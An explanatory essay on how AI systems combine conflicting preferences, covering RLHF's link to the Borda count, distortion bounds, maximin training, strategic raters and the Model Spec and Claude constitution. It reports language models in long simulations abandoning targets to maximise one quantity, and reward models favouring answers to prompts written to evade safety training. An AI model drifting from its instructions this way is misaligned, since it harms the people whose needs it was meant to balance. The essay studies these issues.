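Suppose the delegates don't know whether the universe contains 1 unit of resources or a million, and think both equally likely. Half of them hold a linear view and care about how many units they control. The other half care about their share of control, whatever the size of the universe. Without a deal, the linear delegates can expect to control about 250,000 units, and the others can expect a 50% share. If the linear delegates give up all control of the small universe in return for 90% control of the large one, they can expect 450,000 units, and the others can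 expect an average share of 55%. Both sides gain in expectation, but the linear view has no say if the universe turns out to be small.

Wei Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. The most obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Under some decision theories, people should follow the plan they would have chosen before learning where they were, but under others they should do what is best given what they know now. Theories of the second kind give no reason to honour an imaginary contract. But refusing all such trades could leave the delegates with a policy that every one of them expected to be worse than an available alternative.

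It is also hard to say which universes count as small, since a universe of twenty billion galaxies is small only compared with a larger one. If the universe might be infinite, the linear delegates would give up their influence in every finite universe, however vast, for a little more in an infinite one. This is the same recklessness that made the St Petersburg gamble troubling. The linear delegates would also want to keep their influence here as long as there was even a tiny chance that we live in one of the large universes.

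The argument also doesn't help parties like Ana. A view that needs only 0.01% of either universe can be satisfied without any such deal, so extra influence in the small one wouldn't benefit it. The argument doesn't justify taking computing time from Cora either, because she is a separate person, not a delegate the AI imagines, and the AI can't hold her to a bargain she never made.

### Dividing a real budget between worldviews

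Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has had to make this kind of decision when allocating its grants. Some grants help people alive today, others help farm animals, and others aim to protect the long-term future. Which of these looks best depends on assumptions that are very hard to test, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's. If Open Philanthropy simply maximised expected value, a small change in one assumption could move nearly its whole budget.

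In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, described its alternative, worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that it finds highly plausible. One reason is that returns diminish as more money goes to any one area. Another, which resembles the moral parliament, is that people with different worldviews might agree in advance to share the money if none of them knew whose worldview the person in charge would find best. Karnofsky later added that a worldview should get more when it offers an unusually good opportunity at only an ordinary cost to the others.

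That addition addresses part of a serious weakness: fixed shares can waste good opportunities. Suppose a foundation has $100 million a year and always gives half to human causes and half to animal causes. In both years, $1,000 can help one person, but it can help 100 animals in the first year and only 10 in the second. Over the two years, the foundation helps 100,000 people and 5.5 million animals. If it spent everything on animals in the first year and everything on people in the second, it would help just as many people and 10 million animals. Fixed shares therefore miss gains from trade that could benefit both sides, although these gains would be smaller if returns diminished within each year.

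The policy also requires someone to decide what counts as a separate worldview. If concern for chickens and concern for fish each had its own share, animals might get twice as much money as they would from a single share, just as Cora could get more computing time by posing as several people. A committed total utilitarian would object to the policy itself, because it knowingly spends money on things that do much less good by utilitarian standards.

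Worldview diversification differs from real bargaining because the foundation chooses both the worldviews and their shares. Farm animals and future generations can't reject the terms, and the poor people the grants are meant to help have little chance to. An AI serving Ana, Ben and Cora could show them a proposed deal and let each refuse it.

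## How AI systems combine the preferences of many people

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people, but they usually do it through training, with no bargaining involved. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Many people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer one score. It assumes that people choose answer a over answer b with probability e^r(a)/(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. An answer that scores 1 point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.
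3. The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The formula describes a single person who sometimes wavers, but the choices come from many people who disagree, and the reward model has no record of who made each choice. If 73% of people always prefer one answer and 27% always prefer the other, the two answers get the same scores as they would from one person who picks the first answer 73% of the time.

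### A voting rule inside the reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure's scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, if there is enough data and people compare every pair of answers equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

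The three fixed schedules from the discussion of normalisation show how this works. The table gives, for each person, the share of comparisons that each schedule wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Schedule | Units for Ana, Ben, Cora | Ana | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10, 15, 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben and Cora | 0, 30, 70 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Cora only | 0, 0, 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

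The schedule for Ben and Cora wins. Cora's column would be the same if each unit were worth 0.01 to her, 0.2 or a million, because the comparisons record only which schedule she prefers. As Siththaranjan and colleagues show, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking. Even a utility monster can't rate an answer above the 100th percentile, so nobody can determine the outcome just by gaining enormously from it.

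A large group can still control the outcome. If two more people wanted Cora's project to have as much computing time as possible, the schedule that gives her everything would win by 3.25 to 2.75. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for each of 80% of users and raises it by 100 points for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant would raise average utility by 19.2 points, but it would lose four comparisons in five.

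Siththaranjan and colleagues think that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't treat this as a reason to follow whoever cares most. They also found that the Borda count ranks answers by average utility under certain conditions, mainly that people disagree about every answer in the same way. Without such conditions, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that ranking, however much data it has.

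The result can also depend on which answers people compare. Suppose we add two schedules that give Cora 99 or 98 units and everyone else nothing. The schedule for everyone now wins by 1.75 to 1.625, because Ben prefers it to all three Cora-only schedules. This happens even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody would pick either of the new schedules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, lists this weakness to near-copies, or clones, among the problems that training inherits from voting. In training, a language model often writes the answers that people compare, so the kinds of answers it tends to write can influence whose preferences win.

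### How much welfare comparisons lose

People choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices contain some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much of this information training can use. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

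In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how consistently people choose. The smallest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Without a limit on how far training can move the language model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
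|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The unavoidable part comes from populations in which a few people have a great deal at stake. Suppose β = 5 and about one person in 40 gets a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. When a is one of the options, the minority nearly always chooses it, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. Across the population, every comparison comes out at 50-50. Answer a has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

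For insatiable preferences, the bound on utilities matters as much as the formula. Raising everyone's maximum utility from 1 to 10, without changing how they choose between answers they value almost equally, has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. The possible loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to the largest utility anyone can have. If one of the raters were a utility monster, a utilitarian would see this growing loss as waste, while Ana and Ben would see it as protection, because a monster that chose consistently would have hardly more influence than a person who cared a fair amount.

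RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose people mostly compare two ordinary answers, a and b, with a third answer, c, that most of them love. A tiny minority likes only b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does. The reward model then scores b above a, although a is much better on average. If the original model almost never gives c, training can't make c common, so the trained model mostly gives b. In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

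Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other allowed mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the smallest possible distortion with or without the limit. Their example of RLHF doing badly relies on people comparing answers that the original model rarely gives. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare answers drawn from that model. The verdict on RLHF is also disputed. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a paper that revisits the question, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

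An AI that knows something about its users can also give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the best possible bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The chatbot could use the same approach to tell only low-income students about the Pell Grant. But this works because Ana's answer takes nothing away from Ben, whereas she can't have the computing time that he is using.

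### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also protect minorities by training a model to do better for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that no single reward can represent people with diverse preferences. They proposed learning a separate reward for each group and then applying the maximin principle, which here means training the language model to make the lowest of these rewards as high as possible. Their method again includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

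*MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to mix preferences after training, relates this objective to a weighted sum. The sum becomes the maximin objective when the weights are always chosen to make it as small as possible. If three groups have rewards of 3, 5 and 9, all the weight goes to the group with 3, and small changes in the other two groups' rewards don't affect the sum. A group that dislikes every answer could therefore dominate training, just as Dan, the patient whom treatment barely helped, received the whole stock under maximin.

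Learned rewards make this worse because their zero point is as arbitrary as that of any other utility scale. Suppose the developer has these scores for two answers:

| Scores | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's group | 1 | 0 |
| Cora's group | −5 | −4.9 |
| Cora's group with 10 added | 5 | 5.1 |

With the first two rows, maximin selects Y, because −4.9 is better than −5. Ana's group loses one point so that Cora's can gain 0.1. If the developer adds 10 to the scores of Cora's group, maximin selects X, even though nobody's choices have changed. A group may therefore look hardest to please only because of how the developer fitted its scores. Measuring each group's gain from a common starting point would set the zero, but the developer would still have to justify that starting point and put the gains on one scale.

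Later work offers less extreme protection than maximin. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may be harmed. Maximin is the special case with the strictest limit that can be met for everyone. With a looser limit, the AI can help other people once the worst-off group is within it. Dan would be guaranteed some resources but wouldn't take them all. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the links between social choice and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning are still preliminary research rather than settled practice.

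Another way to protect minorities is to look for signs of disagreement in the reward model's scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of a set of prompts written to get around safety training. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4% in one version of their method. That version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method needs no list of groups, but it shares some of maximin's weakness, since a few people who hate every interesting answer could pull down the bottom of those answers' ranges.

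### People who answer strategically

Raters who understand how training works may not answer honestly. In the Borda table, Ana gets nothing because the schedule for Ben and Cora wins. She is indifferent between that schedule and the Cora-only one, but if she claims to prefer the Cora-only schedule, all three schedules tie at 1.5. A random tie-break would then give her a one in three chance of getting her 10 units.

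Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that one person who strategically misreports their preferences can be enough to make existing methods learn a badly misaligned policy. They also proved that any method that never rewards lying must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. With three people, such a method could achieve only a third of the possible welfare.

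The uniform rule for dividing a stock avoids this problem because each person cares only about their own share. A trained model has one set of behaviors that affects everyone, so a change that pleases Cora can directly displease Ben.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a cautious method based on medians. If someone's reported liking for some feature of an answer is already above the median, exaggerating it doesn't move the median. Under certain assumptions about the data, the method gives people little reason to lie, and the policy it learns approaches the best one as the number of people and comparisons grows.

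Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent exaggeration by letting each person vote on how the model should decide each case and counting only the direction of the vote. But Ben's need for the heart monitor would then count exactly as much as somebody else's mild dislike of it. Another rule they study picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, since a person's answers matter only if that person is chosen. But Cora would have a one in three chance of being picked, and she would then take all 100 units.

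An AI could also learn from what people do instead of what they say. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended this to several people with different preferences. In one version, the robot watches people choose among options that reward them, then acts to maximise their total reward. A person who picks a worse option to mislead the robot loses some of their own reward, which makes lying less attractive. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a "collegial" way of learning preferences in which honesty is always each person's best strategy.

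In the computing example, Ana might lose little by misleading the robot. During a trial week with plenty of spare capacity, she could run useless jobs to look as if she needed 50 units, and she would lose something only if those jobs delayed her own photographs. Cora wouldn't have to pretend, since she would use everything she was given. The robot can learn from demonstrations that a person wants a lot, but not how much that want should count against other people's.

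### When people disagree about the facts

So far, the AI's stakeholders have differed only in what they want. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) asks what an efficient AI should do if its stakeholders also have different beliefs. The paper calls a plan efficient if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

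In Harsanyi's weighted sum, which assumes shared beliefs, the weights stay fixed. With different beliefs, they change:

1. The AI chooses a plan in advance that covers everything it might observe. The plan maximises a weighted sum of each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own probabilities.
2. What the AI does after a particular observation matters to a person in proportion to how likely they thought that observation was.
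3. Once the AI makes the observation, it therefore acts as if it had multiplied each person's weight by the probability they gave it.

People whose predictions come true gain influence, and the others lose it. This shift follows from what each person would have wanted in advance, so nobody has to decide to punish bad forecasters.

The shift is more extreme when people value every unit equally than when each extra unit matters less to them. Suppose Cora and a rival would otherwise split 100 units evenly, and both value every unit equally. Cora thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and her rival thinks there is a 20% chance. If the AI gives all 100 units to Cora if it rains and to her rival if it doesn't, each of them expects 80 units instead of 50, so both prefer this to an even split. If they both had logarithmic utility, the efficient plan with equal starting weights would give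 Cora 80 units if it rains and 20 if it doesn't, with the rest going to her rival.

People with modest wants can lose too. Suppose the AI has 100 units of computing time to allocate each day and starts with the values from range normalisation, which are 0.1 for each of Ana's useful units, about 0.033 for each of Ben's and 0.01 for each of Cora's. Each day Cora assigns a 60% probability to what actually happens, while Ana and Ben assign it 50%, so Cora's weight rises by a fifth a day relative to theirs. After seven days her units count for more than Ben's, and he gets nothing. After thirteen days Ana gets nothing either, and Cora gets all 100 units because her forecasts were slightly better, though they may have had nothing to do with computing time.

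The AI can be efficient without accepting this. Always giving Ana 10 units and Ben 30 is also efficient, since neither can gain anything more and Cora can gain only if one of them loses. People's agreement to a bet is also weaker evidence that the bet is good when they agree only because they disagree about the facts, since at least one of them must be mistaken. Someone who thinks an event is impossible would permanently lose all influence if it happened, which is a harsh penalty for overconfidence. An AI could first pool people's evidence and then use a shared forecast to evaluate everyone's plans, but this would override some of their beliefs.

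### Keeping to a target

All these methods assume that an AI that has learned a satiable preference will treat it as satiable. Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested this in 2025 by putting language models in charge of simple simulations that ran for many steps. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature, and both too much and too little counted as failure. In others, it had to balance several goals at once. The models often did well at first but then began pushing a single quantity ever higher, and they rarely recovered.

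The models' early success suggests that they understood the instructions but failed to keep following them. An AI with this tendency might give Ana her 10 units for weeks and then start giving her 20 or 50, as though she had Cora's preferences. The extra units would be wasted on her, and Ben could lose what he needed. Newer models may be much better at this, but a developer would have to test them over long runs to find out, because a short test would have missed the problem in the older models.

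### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a document on how their models should behave. Both documents deal with conflicting demands largely by specifying who has authority over what.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. The updated spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people the model's actions affect.

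The Spec does not require the model to maximise total welfare. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that followed the Spec would therefore have no instruction to give everything to a utility monster just because doing so would raise the total. The new version also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If years of deprivation had taught Ben to ask for only five units, the model could tell him that 30 were available, but it shouldn't decide for him that he wanted them.

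People who are affected but give no instructions are in a weaker position. Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, though he reports that this may make little practical difference. If Cora were the only user, she could tell the model not to worry about slowing down other people's jobs. Ana and Ben would then depend on the rules about harm and care, which are easier to apply to a heart monitor than to holiday photographs.

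A chain of command also can't settle a conflict between people at the same level. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later message could override an earlier one from the same level. This makes sense when one user changes their mind, but if Ana, Ben and Cora shared a conversation and the model applied the rule literally, whoever wrote last would decide who got the computing time.

Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the 84-page document explains what Claude should consider when balancing conflicting interests. Under the constitution, Claude should be broadly safe, which means not undermining human oversight of AI, and broadly ethical. Lawfare describes the constitution as setting high-level values without dictating exact actions.

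Under Claude's constitution, an operator who builds a product with Claude can give users authority over different matters, such as putting one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Claude would then know who decides how to divide the computing time, but not which division is fair. Where people's values conflict, Claude is meant to favour actions that a wide range of people could reasonably accept. This is close to the contractualist standard in the first section, and Claude would have to use its own judgment to decide how many units each person gets. Equal awards and proportional division both have reasonable defenders, and Ben's share differs by almost 9 units between them when Cora claims the whole stock.

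Anthropic also expects to revise the constitution in important ways. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* proposes that the company commit to consulting at least Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led its writing, and the latest Claude Opus model before any change. The company would also commit to saying publicly if it overrides either of them. Under that proposal, users such as Ana, Ben and Cora would still have no say in the rules for settling their disputes.
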